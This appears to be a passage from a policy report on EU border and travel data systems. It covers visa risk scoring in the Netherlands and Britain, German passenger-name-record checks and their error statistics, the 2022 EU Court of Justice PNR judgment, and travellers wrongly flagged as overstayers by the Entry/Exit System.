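That is much later than the EU first intended. In October 2023 ministers endorsed a start in autumn 2026. In March 2025, after delays to the EES, they moved it to 2027 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2025). In November 2025 eu-LISA adopted a work programme that still gave 2027 but marked the date as unconfirmed, and it planned only to begin testing in 2026 (eu-LISA, 2025). The Council of the EU (2026) then put a revised plan for the years after 2026 on its agenda for 5 March, and ministers adopted it.

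The Commission's visa strategy says that the EU's systems will be interoperable by 2028. The central system could be ready that year and countries could join it over the next two years, though every earlier date for the revised VIS has slipped. The Commission can set the start date only after it has adopted the remaining technical laws, eu-LISA has completed its tests and the member states have reported that they are ready.

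By November 2024 the Commission had adopted seven of the 12 technical laws that the revised VIS needs. The five still in preparation included the two laws that will define the risks behind the profiles, as Article 9j requires. eu-LISA spent €12.7 million on the revised VIS in the year to November 2024. The Commission reported that a longer timetable raises the cost because part of what eu-LISA pays its contractors depends on how long the contracts run.

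### The Dutch foreign ministry's scores

The Dutch foreign ministry has had its own scoring system since 2015. The non-profit investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed it in April 2023, drawing on a whistleblower's account and internal documents.

The ministry's algorithm calculated a risk score for people applying for short-stay visas, using inputs that included nationality, sex and age. Applicants with a high score went onto an "intensive track", which could mean a longer investigation and a later decision. Most of them would have had no way of knowing this, because a request for more documents looks the same whether an official's judgment or a score prompted it.

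In 2022 the ministry's data protection officer, an employee who independently checks that the organisation obeys privacy law, had already urged it to stop the profiling immediately because it might be discriminating by nationality and sex. The ministry continued, which it was free to do because a data protection officer can only advise.

The ministry replied to the reporters that the score only helped officials judge how closely to look at an application, and that an official made every decision.

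Nationality and sex raise different problems in risk scoring. EU visa policy already treats people differently by nationality, since Ghanaians need a visa and Japanese citizens do not, so a ministry can argue that scoring by nationality only refines a distinction in the law. Visa policy makes no such distinction between men and women. If men from a certain country overstay more often than women, the ministry can say that sex is a useful predictor, but using it would still make individual men wait because of what other men did.

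In February 2023, two months before the investigation appeared, an appeal court in The Hague barred Dutch border police from using ethnicity, even as one of several factors, to choose whom to check on arrival from other Schengen countries. The ruling rejected an argument that defenders of risk scores often use, that a sensitive trait is acceptable as long as it is only one of several, though it did not concern visas or nationality as such.

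The data protection officer's advice addressed a legal risk and did not measure how many people the score had harmed. Counting refusals on the intensive track would not measure that either, for reasons that also apply to the British tool.

### Britain's traffic lights and New Zealand's deportation model

From 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. The ministry kept a secret list of nationalities it considered higher risk, and applicants of those nationalities were more likely to be rated red. According to Foxglove, a legal non-profit that campaigned against the tool, officials examined red applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them much more often.

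British equality law lets ministers authorise officials to treat nationalities differently in immigration decisions, so the tool's use of nationality was not automatically illegal. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group working with Foxglove, challenged the tool in court in 2020, arguing that it exceeded what the law allowed and amounted to racial discrimination. In early August, before a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August and redesign the process. It promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in doing so, but did not accept the campaigners' allegations. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite the tool as an example of governments' eagerness to deploy discriminatory or unreliable systems. The withdrawal suggests that the Home Office was unsure of its case, but no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

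The campaigners also objected to how the Home Office chose nationalities for the list. They said it relied partly on its own statistics on refusals and immigration breaches. Past refusals could therefore justify closer scrutiny, which could lead to more refusals. The ETIAS rules risk creating the same feedback loop.

Refusal statistics can make one country's applicants look riskier than another's even if officials never make an unfair decision. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries submit a false document. Officials give one country's files an intensive check that finds 90% of the false documents, and the other country's files a quick check that finds half. They will refuse 9% of applicants from the first country and 5% from the second, all correctly. In the next year's statistics, the first country will look almost twice as risky, although false documents are equally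 common in both.

New Zealand's immigration service dropped a similar tool in 2018. The service had used traits such as age, sex and ethnicity to predict which overstayers were likely to commit crimes or run up hospital bills, so that it could decide whom to deport first. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that the government withdrew the tool after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students. Because the people it ranked had already lost their right to stay, the defence that it only sorted cases is stronger here than it is for visas. Even so, a person near the top of the list could be deported while someone in the same legal position further down still had time to look for a lawyer.

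### Does a score only sort files?

Consulates sort visa files even without software, and there is a good practical case for doing so. They have limited staff, and most applicants are harmless. If officials spend ten minutes on a simple case and an hour on a doubtful one, they will probably catch more false documents than if they spend twenty minutes on each, and most people will get a faster answer.

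A risk label can lead to delay, extra checks or refusal for a visa applicant, even when an official makes the final decision. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "automated decision-making" even for cases in which an official decides partly on the basis of a computer's flag. The label can affect the applicant whether or not one accepts that definition.

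Delay is the simplest of the three. Schengen consulates normally have to decide within 15 days, but they can take up to 45 if a case needs further scrutiny. If Kofi applies 30 days before the wedding, a decision within 15 days will reach him in time. If a label on his file triggers extra checks that take the full 45 days, the consulate may approve his visa two weeks after the wedding. The approval will count as a success for him and for the system in the statistics, even though the extra checks made him miss the wedding.

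Applicants spend money and time on extra checks even when they pass. The checks also give officials more chances to find a problem, such as an unexplained deposit in six months of bank statements that other applicants don't have to produce.

Refusals are the hardest to interpret. Critics often note that officials refuse high-risk applicants more often, and defenders reply that a working score should produce this result. An invented example shows why refusal rates alone can't settle this dispute. Suppose a tool rates 20,000 applicants red and 80,000 green, and 20% of the red group and 5% of the green group are ineligible.

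If officials treat red and green files alike, they detect 80% of ineligible applicants and wrongly refuse 3% of eligible ones. If they act on the label, they become suspicious of red files and hurry through green ones. They then detect 90% of ineligible applicants with red files and wrongly refuse 10% of eligible ones. For green files, the rates are 50% and 1%.

| | Officials treat both groups alike | Officials act on the label |
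|---|---|---|
| Red applicants refused | 3,680 (18.4%) | 5,200 (26.0%) |
| Green applicants refused | 5,480 (6.9%) | 2,760 (3.5%) |
| Eligible red applicants wrongly refused | 480 (3%) | 1,600 (10%) |
| Eligible green applicants wrongly refused | 2,280 (3%) | 760 (1%) |
| Ineligible applicants approved | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Red applicants face far more refusals in both columns. When officials treat everyone alike, the gap comes entirely from the groups' different base rates of ineligibility, and an eligible applicant has the same 3% chance of refusal whatever the label. When officials act on the label, an eligible red applicant is ten times as likely to be refused as an eligible green one. Officials also admit more ineligible people overall, because they are less strict with the much larger green group, so acting on the label weakens enforcement too.

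Outsiders usually see only the refusal rates. Rates of 26% for red applicants and 3.5% for green ones do not prove bias, because officials who treated everyone alike would produce almost exactly the same figures if 30% of red applicants and 0.6% of green ones were ineligible. Publishing refusal rates by label would still be useful, since a gap that widened after a tool was introduced would need explaining, but the rates alone would not show how the label affects decisions.

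A better test would hide the label on some files. A consular service could pick 4,000 red files at random, show officials the label on a random half, and handle the rest as ordinary applications. In the example, officials would refuse about 520 of the 2,000 applicants with visible labels and about 368 of the 2,000 with hidden ones. Because the files were split at random, seeing the label must have caused nearly all of the difference of about 152 refusals. This test would be easier to defend politically than approving flagged ETIAS applicants at random, because an official would still examine every file and could still refuse it. Real database matches, such as an SIS alert, could stay visible.

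The test would show that the label affected decisions, but not whether it improved them. In the example, about 40 of the 152 extra refusals would be right and 112 wrong. Experienced officials could estimate that split by re-examining a sample of refusals and approvals from both halves without seeing the labels or the original decisions.

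## Checking airline passengers against police records and patterns

Figures already exist on how often police checks on airline passengers flag the wrong person. Germany has run these checks since 2018, and its government publishes statistics when members of parliament ask for them. No such figures can exist yet for ETIAS, which is not running, or for profiling in the shared visa system, which is years away.

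The checks use passenger name records (PNR), the booking data airlines hold on each traveller. A record can contain the passenger's name, contact details, route, travel dates, baggage, payment method and companions on the same booking. The checks cover EU citizens as well as foreigners, so a German family flying home from a holiday in Turkey goes through them too.

### From booking to police check

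The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or PNR Directive, provides the legal basis for these checks. It requires airlines to send the booking data for every flight between the EU and a non-EU country to a passenger information unit, an office that each member state sets up. Member states may add flights between EU countries. The units may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime. Serious crime means offences on a fixed list, such as drug trafficking and money laundering, that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

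Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's computers can compare the bookings with police databases (data matching) and with pre-set criteria (profiling). An official must review every hit individually before the unit passes it to the police or customs. The criteria must be "targeted, proportionate and specific" and may not be based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things. The ban does not cover age, sex or nationality.

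Germany's unit, part of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), compares passengers with the national police database and with SIS, the shared European database of alerts. German officials call the pre-set criteria "patterns". A hypothetical pattern for drug couriers might pick out passengers on a certain route who booked the day before departure, paid in cash and will fly back within three days, but leave out anyone travelling with children.

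The German federal government described the method in August 2022 in answer to questions from the Left party. According to its reply, *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, police forces and customs request patterns in writing. Each pattern starts from what investigators know about how offenders operate, and combines features that raise suspicion with features that reduce it. The unit sometimes tests a draft on selected passenger data to keep the number of people who fit it as low as possible. At that time, none of its patterns came from passenger data alone.

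This is a sounder way to write a profile than the EU's plan for ETIAS, which can start from a nationality's overstay rate. An investigator can explain that a courier who has to collect a package and return quickly will probably book a short trip. The method still depends on whom the police have caught before, because they know little about how other smugglers work.

In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, according to the German government's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). The Federal Police, who guard the borders, had requested 53 of them, customs 27 and the BKA three. German law requires a review of each pattern at least every six months. The oldest had been in use since December 2021, so officials must have extended it several times.

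### What became of Germany's flags in 2025

The 2025 figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The unit counts "cases", combining several hits on the same passenger and flight into one, and counts frequent flyers once for each trip.

| Stage in 2025 | Number | Per million passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whose data airlines sent | 176,893,553 | |
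| Cases from database matches | 242,427 | 1,370 |
| Cases from patterns | 4,615 | 26 |
| Cases forwarded after review | 100,406 | 568 |
| Forwarded because of an object, such as a document | 76,204 | 431 |
| Measures against people whom officers met and identified | 12,819 | 72 |
| Arrests | 1,556 | 9 |

Officials forwarded about 41% of the 247,042 cases to the police or customs and dropped the rest. If the unit's 100 staff had shared the cases equally and done nothing else, each would have handled about eleven per working day. That leaves time to check each case properly, probably more time than officials would have in a system with much broader profiles.

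About three-quarters of the forwarded cases concerned objects, mostly documents, judging by earlier answers. Some of these passengers were presumably using someone else's stolen passport. Others may have reported their own passport lost, then found it and forgotten to tell the police. The government has not evaluated what happened in any of the 76,204 cases.

The 12,819 measures concern people whom officers met at the airport and confirmed were the subjects of alerts. Arrests made up 12% of the measures. Officers carried out an open check in 5,408 cases, and another 2,549 cases involved alerts for discreet observation or checks. A further 2,848 involved alerts issued only to locate a person, who may be a witness or a suspect. Officers refused entry to 458 people.

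The system's precision depends on what counts as a correct flag. It is 41% if an official must confirm the flag at the desk, about 5% if the flag must lead to a measure against an identified person, and 0.6% if it must lead to an arrest. The last two figures are too low, because they count every stolen document as an error and because discreet observation is a legitimate purpose of an alert. The first is too high, because an official who forwards a case has confirmed that the data match, not that the passenger has done anything wrong.

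### Comparing the years

Officials forwarded 20% of flags in 2022 and 41% in 2025. Germany appears to have changed what it counts, so the increase may not mean that the system became twice as accurate.

| Year | Passengers (millions) | Unit counted | Flags | Forwarded | Share forwarded | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.9 | Hits | 237,700 | 24,561 | 10% | 460 |
| 2021 | 62.7 | Hits | 309,696 | 46,958 | 15% | 1,052 |
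| 2022 | about 122 | Hits, databases only | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% | 607 in first half |
| 2023 | 125.7 | Hits | 383,778 | 68,856 | 18% | 1,484 |
| 2024 | 153.7 | Cases | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42% | 1,525 |
| 2025 | 176.9 | Cases | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% | 1,556 |

The Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, from June 2024, gives the figures for 2022 and 2023. The government reported the number of technical hits for 2023, but for 2024 it reported the number of cases that the hits had produced. Between those two years, passengers rose by 22% and forwarded cases by 31%, while flags fell by 44%. Better software might explain part of that fall, but the change of unit is a simpler explanation. If each case contains two hits on average, the 2022 figures would give a share of about 40%, almost the same as in 2025.

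The Left party's own calculation for 2022 also mixes units. Its members of parliament reported that officers had met 19,827 people who were wanted or otherwise of interest, and concluded that these made up 0.005% of passengers. But they divided by 424.3 million data records, and airlines send the same passenger's data several times. In the first half of 2022 there were about 3.5 records per passenger. At that ratio, the records cover about 122 million passengers and the share is roughly 0.016%, or one passenger in 6,200, which is still tiny but three times the party's figure.

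Arrests rose by only 5% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of passengers rose by 41%. There were about 17 arrests per million passengers in 2021 and about nine in 2025. Travellers during the pandemic were an unusual group, but the rate kept falling after it ended. The unit was connecting more airlines and adding more flights inside the EU, and the extra passengers seem to have included a smaller share of people the police wanted to arrest.

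Some entries also look copied from one year to the next. The government reported 616 arrests on flights within the EU for both 2023 and 2024. It put the BKA unit's operating costs, excluding staff, at exactly €6,419.58 in both 2024 and 2025. Neither figure affects the main totals, but the repetition suggests that nobody checks these answers very carefully.

### What the German figures leave out

The government publishes no separate results for patterns. They produced fewer than 2% of cases in 2025, so they hardly affect the overall share of cases that officials forwarded. That share would be the same if officials had forwarded no pattern cases and 41.4% of database cases, or every pattern case and 39.5% of database cases. It therefore can't be used to judge how accurate the patterns are.

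The number of measures doesn't show how well the patterns work, because the government counts only passengers who turned out to be the person in an alert. An unlisted smuggler whom customs caught because of a pattern would apparently not appear in the table. The unit could publish how many of the 4,615 cases it forwarded and how many led officers to find drugs, weapons or a trafficking victim, without revealing any pattern.

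The reasons for dropping 146,636 cases are also missing. A reviewer may have found that the passenger merely shared a name and birth date with a wanted person, or that the passenger was the right person but the alert concerned an offence too minor for the PNR rules. Only the first is a false positive in the usual sense, and it would call for better matching, while the second would call for a narrower selection of alerts.

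It is also impossible to tell how often police stopped the wrong person. Excluding the object cases, there were about 24,200 forwarded cases and 12,819 measures. The units may not match exactly, but nearly half of these cases appear to have ended without a recorded measure. In some, the passenger never boarded, since airlines also send data on people who book but don't travel. In others, officers may have questioned someone and found that it was a mistake. Being questioned by mistake affects an innocent passenger far more than a hit that an official dismisses in an office.

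The figures do not count suspects the system missed. Airlines connected to it carried about 91% of passengers in early 2026, and private flights are exempt. A wanted person can also travel under a name that is not in any alert. Estimating the number of such people would require an independent check of a random sample of passengers, which would still find only those the police could recognise.

### Five wrong flags in six

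The best-known figure for the whole EU is older and worse than the German one. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people picked out by the automated checks were wrong matches. The EU's Court of Justice used this figure in a 2022 judgment on the PNR Directive. The advocate general, who advised the Court in the case, had cited it from a working document that accompanied the European Commission's *Review of Directive 2016/681* (2020).

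The figure combines database and pattern matches, and the Commission built it from national statistics. In the same document, the Commission warned that these statistics were "not fully standardised". The German members of parliament who questioned the government in 2022 quoted this warning and added that the Commission had not published the underlying numbers.

The German data suggest that the five-in-six figure is plausible but could mislead. Officials in Germany dropped between 80% and 90% of hits in every year from 2020 to 2023. The share fell to about 59% when the government began to count cases instead of hits. If other countries also reported hits to the Commission, the share of *people* wrongly flagged may have been lower than five in six, because one mistaken identity can produce several hits, though it would still have been high.

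When a system searches a large group for a few people, a large share of its flags are normally wrong. The legal question was whether this made the checks on everyone else unlawful.

### The 2022 judgment

The organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the country's Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In case C-817/19, the CJEU (2022) found that the EU's PNR Directive sets up "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance that seriously interferes with privacy. It still upheld the Directive by interpreting it narrowly, and member states must follow that interpretation when they apply their own laws.

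A unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. The Directive refers to "relevant" databases, which could have let units search intelligence services' files and build a detailed picture of anyone who bought a plane ticket, but the Court ruled that out. The Court also required the offence to have at least an indirect link with air travel, such as a suspect's flight abroad after a murder.

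The Directive calls the criteria "pre-determined", so the Court concluded that a unit may not use machine learning that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot review the hit properly and the passenger cannot challenge it in court.

It is less clear whether the judgment forbids a model that engineers train on past smuggling cases, test and then freeze. Such a model doesn't rewrite its own criteria, so the Court's description of a forbidden system does not clearly cover it. But a reviewer may understand it no better than a model that keeps learning, and the second reason applies equally to both. To stay safely within the judgment, a unit could let software suggest patterns from old data, which the Directive allows, and have an official write out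 and approve each one.

The ban on using traits such as religion and ethnic origin also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral-sounding criterion puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. For example, a pattern that flagged short return trips to Jeddah in the pilgrimage season would use only a route and a date but would mostly flag Muslims. The Court accepted the German government's argument that units can instead look at how people prepare and make their journeys, if experience links that conduct to crime. Criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones, and units must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

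Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is sound and whether the process discriminates. If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not forward the case. Units must document their reviews so that others can check them, and the police must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the automated result.

The Directive lets units store everyone's data for five years, with identifying details masked after six months. The Court accepted storing all passengers' data for the first six months. After that, a unit may keep a person's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a hit that an official has confirmed.

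An EU state may check all flights to and from other EU countries only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The decision must have a time limit, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. Otherwise, the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports based on evidence, and reassess the selection regularly.

Investigators can also ask a unit for a particular suspect's past bookings. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must first approve the request. The unit cannot approve it itself because police officers may work there.

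A passenger who wants to challenge a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at stake.

### How many errors are too many?

The Court acknowledged that the number of false positives was "fairly substantial" and that this limited the system's suitability for its purpose. It did not find the system unsuitable, because automated checks had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. In its view, suitability depended essentially on whether human review worked properly.

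The judgment sets no limit on the share of flags that can be wrong. A 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out that the Court never clarified when false positives would make a system disproportionate. The Court's reasoning on suitability would also cover a system that produced 999 wrong flags for every right one, because that system would still identify some dangerous passengers. A unit must revise its criteria and reduce errors, but it can meet these duties by improving a little each year.

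A single limit on wrong flags would be crude. If an official in Wiesbaden dismisses a hit, the passenger loses some privacy, but if a wrong hit survives review, the passenger may be questioned in front of other travellers or miss a connection. It would make more sense to limit the share of police stops that turn out to involve the wrong person, which is one of the figures Germany does not publish.

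Critics disagree about what the Court achieved. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the limits on monitoring flights inside the EU, but its main complaint is in its headline, *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* criticises the Court for upholding indiscriminate surveillance and for rewriting the law to do so. The Directive sets a retention period of five years, not six months, and does not restrict a state's choice to include flights within the EU.

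A police lawyer who reads only the Directive will get several of the rules wrong, including the right to an explanation. Verfassungsblog infers from the judgment that authorities may have to notify passengers after a confirmed hit, yet most national PNR laws contain no such duty. Without a notice, a passenger stopped for extra questions may never learn that a booking pattern was the reason, and so has nothing to challenge.

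### How Germany applied the judgment

Germany made the main changes to its practice by administrative means during 2023. From February that year, the unit applied the requirement of a link between the offence and air travel, and it trained staff to review hits more strictly. In June 2024, two years after the judgment, the government still had no timetable for amending its passenger data act.

These changes may have had a considerable effect. Officers met 19,827 people because of PNR hits in 2022, and the government recorded 9,800 measures against people in 2023, though the two counts do not measure exactly the same thing. Alerts asking for someone's whereabouts led to 3,316 measures in the first half of 2022 alone, but only 2,517 in all of 2023. Arrests did not fall in the same way. This is what one would expect if reviewers had begun to drop minor matters and keep the serious ones.

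The retention rule has worked much as the Court intended. The unit deleted all the data it had collected before 26 April 2023 and now marks each new record for deletion after six months. In 2025 it deleted 585.5 million records automatically and kept about 399,000 in masked form, fewer than one in a thousand. Judges approved 4,247 requests for past data in 2024, but the government did not say how many they refused.

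It is less clear whether Germany is following the rule on flights inside the EU. Since 14 February 2023 the unit has processed these flights only where an assessment supports it. At the end of 2023 it covered 177 incoming and 354 outgoing routes. By the end of 2025 it covered every incoming route and 235 outgoing ones, and it processed 631,768 flights that year.

Germany may be relying on the exception for a terrorist threat, or it may believe it has separate evidence for each route. In its answers for 2024 and 2025, the government refers to a risk assessment but does not explain it. A selection that includes all arrivals is hard to distinguish from the general collection that the Court allowed only temporarily. The court or independent body that reviews the decision would need to see the evidence.

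Belgium's law had also covered trains and buses. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the limits also apply to other means of transport within the EU. EDRi expected this to be a clear obstacle for governments with similar plans, but in June 2026 the German government was still examining whether to extend the system beyond aircraft.

Other countries have also had to work out the judgment's consequences for themselves. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board issued a statement, *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025). Its topics include automated processing, prior review and retention, all of which the Court had ruled on nearly three years earlier.

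### The governments' case

Governments defend the checks mainly by arguing that terrorists and traffickers travel. When the Commission proposed the Directive in 2011, it cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2006 plot to blow up aircraft between Britain and the United States, and the attempted bombing of a flight to Detroit in December 2009. It also described a trafficking network that bought its victims' air tickets with stolen credit cards, which booking data can reveal. The Court accepted that checks on flights from outside the EU had to cover everyone, because exempting some groups or regions would show criminals how to avoid the checks.

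The German arrests support part of this case. A traveller arriving from outside the Schengen area has to pass passport control, where a guard would often find the same arrest warrant in SIS, so some of the arrests would have happened anyway, though advance notice gives officers time to prepare. But most flights inside the EU have no routine passport check on arrival. The government attributed 616 of the 1,525 arrests in 2024 to such flights, and it's hard to see how the police would have found most of those people at the airport otherwise.

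Investigators also increasingly use past bookings. They and foreign authorities sent the German unit 2,102 requests in 2020 and 7,120 in 2025, and the unit supplied data in 4,580 of the 2025 cases. A record of who travelled with whom can be valuable evidence once they have a suspect.

All of this evidence supports matching and targeted searches. The Directive's more ambitious purpose is to identify people whom nobody suspected before, which only patterns can do, and the published evidence for that is thin. The Left party's members of parliament cited two examples from the Commission's 2020 review. In one, a country refused entry to a person with links to a terrorist organisation, but the Commission's account did not mention a specific planned attack. In the other, police found someone who was already wanted under an arrest warrant from another EU state. Patterns may have produced better successes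 that remain secret for good reasons. Until governments publish at least the number of confirmed pattern cases, outsiders cannot judge whether the profiling is worth its errors.

### The planned central router

Many matching errors come from poor data. A passenger or travel agent types in the booking details, and nobody has to check them against a passport. Airlines also hold advance passenger information (API), which contains details from the passenger's identity document. German border police already use API data from selected routes, separately from the PNR unit, and processed about 26.7 million records in 2025.

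EU Regulations 2025/12 and 2025/13, adopted in December 2024, will require airlines to send API data through a central router that eu-LISA is building. The router will pass the data to the authorities of the right country, for border checks under the first regulation and for police work under the second. Airlines will send the data once for passengers who have checked in and again for those who have boarded.

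This should reduce two of the problems in the German figures. Police could check a booking against a passport number and an exact date of birth, which would clear many people who share a wanted person's name. They would also know who had booked but not travelled. The router will do little for a passenger who fits a courier pattern, such as a short trip booked the day before, because her passport will only confirm who she is.

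The router was still being designed and developed in June 2026. The plan in late 2025 was to work on the detailed rules and the project structure until the end of 2026. The German government expects to have to replace its own API database, which dates from 2008, and says it cannot yet estimate the cost.

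## The Entry/Exit System: overstay flags and linked identities

The EES is the first of the EU's new border systems to flag travellers on a large scale. It counts the days travellers stay and does no profiling. The count is correct as long as border posts record every arrival and departure. Since the launch, some posts have missed arrivals or departures, which also distorts the overstay statistics that will feed the ETIAS and visa profiles.

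### How the system counts days

The limit of 90 days in any 180 applies to all the countries using the system combined, according to EUR-Lex's official summary of the law, *The European Union's Entry/Exit System*. A week in Norway and a week in Greece come out of the same 90 days. The days of arrival and departure both count.

To check a visitor, the system counts the days they spent inside the area during the 180-day window that ends on the day of the check. In a non-leap year, someone who stays from 1 January to 31 March uses exactly 90 days and cannot return until 30 June, when 1 January drops out of the window.

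Border guards used to work out from passport stamps whether travellers had overstayed. The Entry/Exit System (EES) uses electronic records instead. It compiles a list for national authorities of anyone whose permitted stay has run out without a recorded exit, which Jones describes as a way to help the authorities find and expel people.

Staying longer than 90 days is sometimes legal. Authorities granted 11,885 extensions in the first three months of 2026, 6,565 of them to Americans, according to eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026). *EES* (2026), from The Connexion, a newspaper for English speakers in France, attributes the American figure to an old agreement that still lets US citizens stay longer. If an official grants an extension but forgets to enter it in the EES, the visitor will look like an overstayer.

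### A missing exit, step by step

Helen, an invented British traveller, flies to Lisbon on 1 May 2026 and goes home on 10 May. The Portuguese border post records her entry but not her exit. On 12 October she lands in Athens for a week's holiday.

| | What Helen did | What the EES shows |
|---|---|---|
| First trip | 1 to 10 May | From 1 May, no exit |
| Last permitted day of that trip | 29 July | 29 July |
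| Days used by 12 October, including that day | 11 | 165 |
| Result | 79 days left | 75 days over the limit |

The Greek guard may presume that Helen overstayed, but the Schengen border rules let her rebut the presumption with any credible evidence, such as a transport ticket or proof that she was somewhere else. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), the European Union law that created the EES, sets out the data officials must add when a traveller rebuts the presumption.

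Helen does not have to account for all 165 days. A boarding pass for the flight home would be enough. Logically, a dated record of a dental appointment in Leeds in June would be too, because it shows that she had left before her 90 days ran out. A guard could object that she might have come back without being recorded, which is harder to rule out when border posts are known to miss people. Her passport will not help much, because Portugal has stopped stamping passports and Britain does not stamp those of its own citizens.

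If Helen persuades the guard in Athens, she can enter Greece, but the Portuguese record will still need correcting. She can send a request to the authorities of any country that uses the EES, and that country must contact Portugal if it cannot check the facts itself. The law allows 45 days for a reply. EU guidance sends travellers to national data authorities for corrections, according to EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026). If she first hears of the problem at the passport desk, her holiday will be over before she gets an answer. If she does nothing, the EES will keep the faulty record for five years instead of the usual three.

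A missing exit record can also do harm without triggering a flag. If Helen had returned on 1 July, the system would have shown 62 days used instead of 11. She would not yet have been an overstayer, but a guard could have told her to leave within 28 days.

### Why exits go missing

The EES started on 12 October 2025, and countries had 180 days to introduce it at all their border posts. Some introduced it everywhere at once and others went post by post. In December 2025, eu-LISA reported that guards were still stamping passports wherever the system was not yet active. A visitor could therefore enter through an airport that used the EES and leave by a road crossing that did not.

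The system was officially complete on 10 April 2026, but airports could still suspend parts of it when queues grew too long. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported in August that authorities were having to switch the system off when too many passengers arrived. The formal permission to suspend fingerprint and face checks for up to six hours at a time ended on 6 September. On that day, Corry (2026), in *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*, reported an average wait of 13 minutes, but a wait of two and a half hours in Prague.

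Nine countries then got more time: Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, notes that officials in Brussels allowed an indefinite extension after insisting there would be none. The permission is informal. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) reports that it covers some border crossings, and Corry adds that the Commission has set no new deadline. The nine include the countries with the busiest airports in the Schengen area, so the exception probably covers a large share of air travellers.

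A border guard who skips the fingerprints can still scan the passport and record the exit, so a delay in taking fingerprints need not produce false overstays. They become a risk when a border post turns the EES off altogether, or registers people in an older national system that does not send the exit record to the EES.

### The wrong flags so far

The best-documented case is the British novelist Jojo Moyes. Pasola, in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, reports that a guard at Marseille airport stopped Moyes in October 2026 and accused her of overstaying. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in the previous six months, but the EES had no proper record of her leaving Portugal in May. A senior officer told her not to come back until she had sorted the matter out, or she would risk a €10,000 fine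 and a two-year ban.

Moyes was on her way home from a five-day trip, so unless the French entry check had failed too, a guard had admitted her five days earlier with the same faulty record on file. Frommer's' *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* retells the story as if officers had stopped her on arrival, but it adds that Moyes hired an immigration lawyer to correct the record, and that the Portuguese authorities wanted a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of her exit, such as boarding cards. Someone who drove onto a ferry, or threw the boarding card away, would find it much harder to prove their exit.

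Dozens of other readers wrote to Which? with similar stories. One traveller's elderly parents have decided not to visit Europe again because Bilbao airport did not record their exits. Officers on the Serbian-Romanian border held another traveller for two hours because the EES had no record of their entry through the Channel Tunnel, where French checks take place at Folkestone. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an automatic gate rejected a passenger because he had several EES files and the gate could not tell which one to use.

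Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) also describes missed exits that make travellers appear to have broken the 90-day rule, and Rowland's *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (2026) reports on Britons facing fines and entry bans. The "thousands" of victims in headlines are estimates of how many people could be affected. The people who write to consumer groups are also a skewed sample, because they are mostly British and frequent visitors, and someone who never returns to Europe may never learn of a wrong flag.

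### What the official counts measure

The Commission and eu-LISA have regularly published the number of people refused entry since the launch.

| Date | Refusals since launch | Of which linked to the 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 8,180 | Not given |
| 23 February 2026 | 16,000 | About 4,000 |
| 20 April 2026 | About 30,000 | Nearly 7,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 43,728 | 8,739 |
| 20 August 2026 | More than 50,000 | Not given |
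| Late September 2026 | 70,000 | Not given |

The first figure comes from eu-LISA, and the next two from The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026), which reports that the Commission gave the summer figures to Politico. The August total comes from The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026), which also reports 160 million recorded entries and exits. The last figure comes from *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje. The newspaper reports it alongside 210 million entries, but that number probably includes exits too, as the 160 million did.

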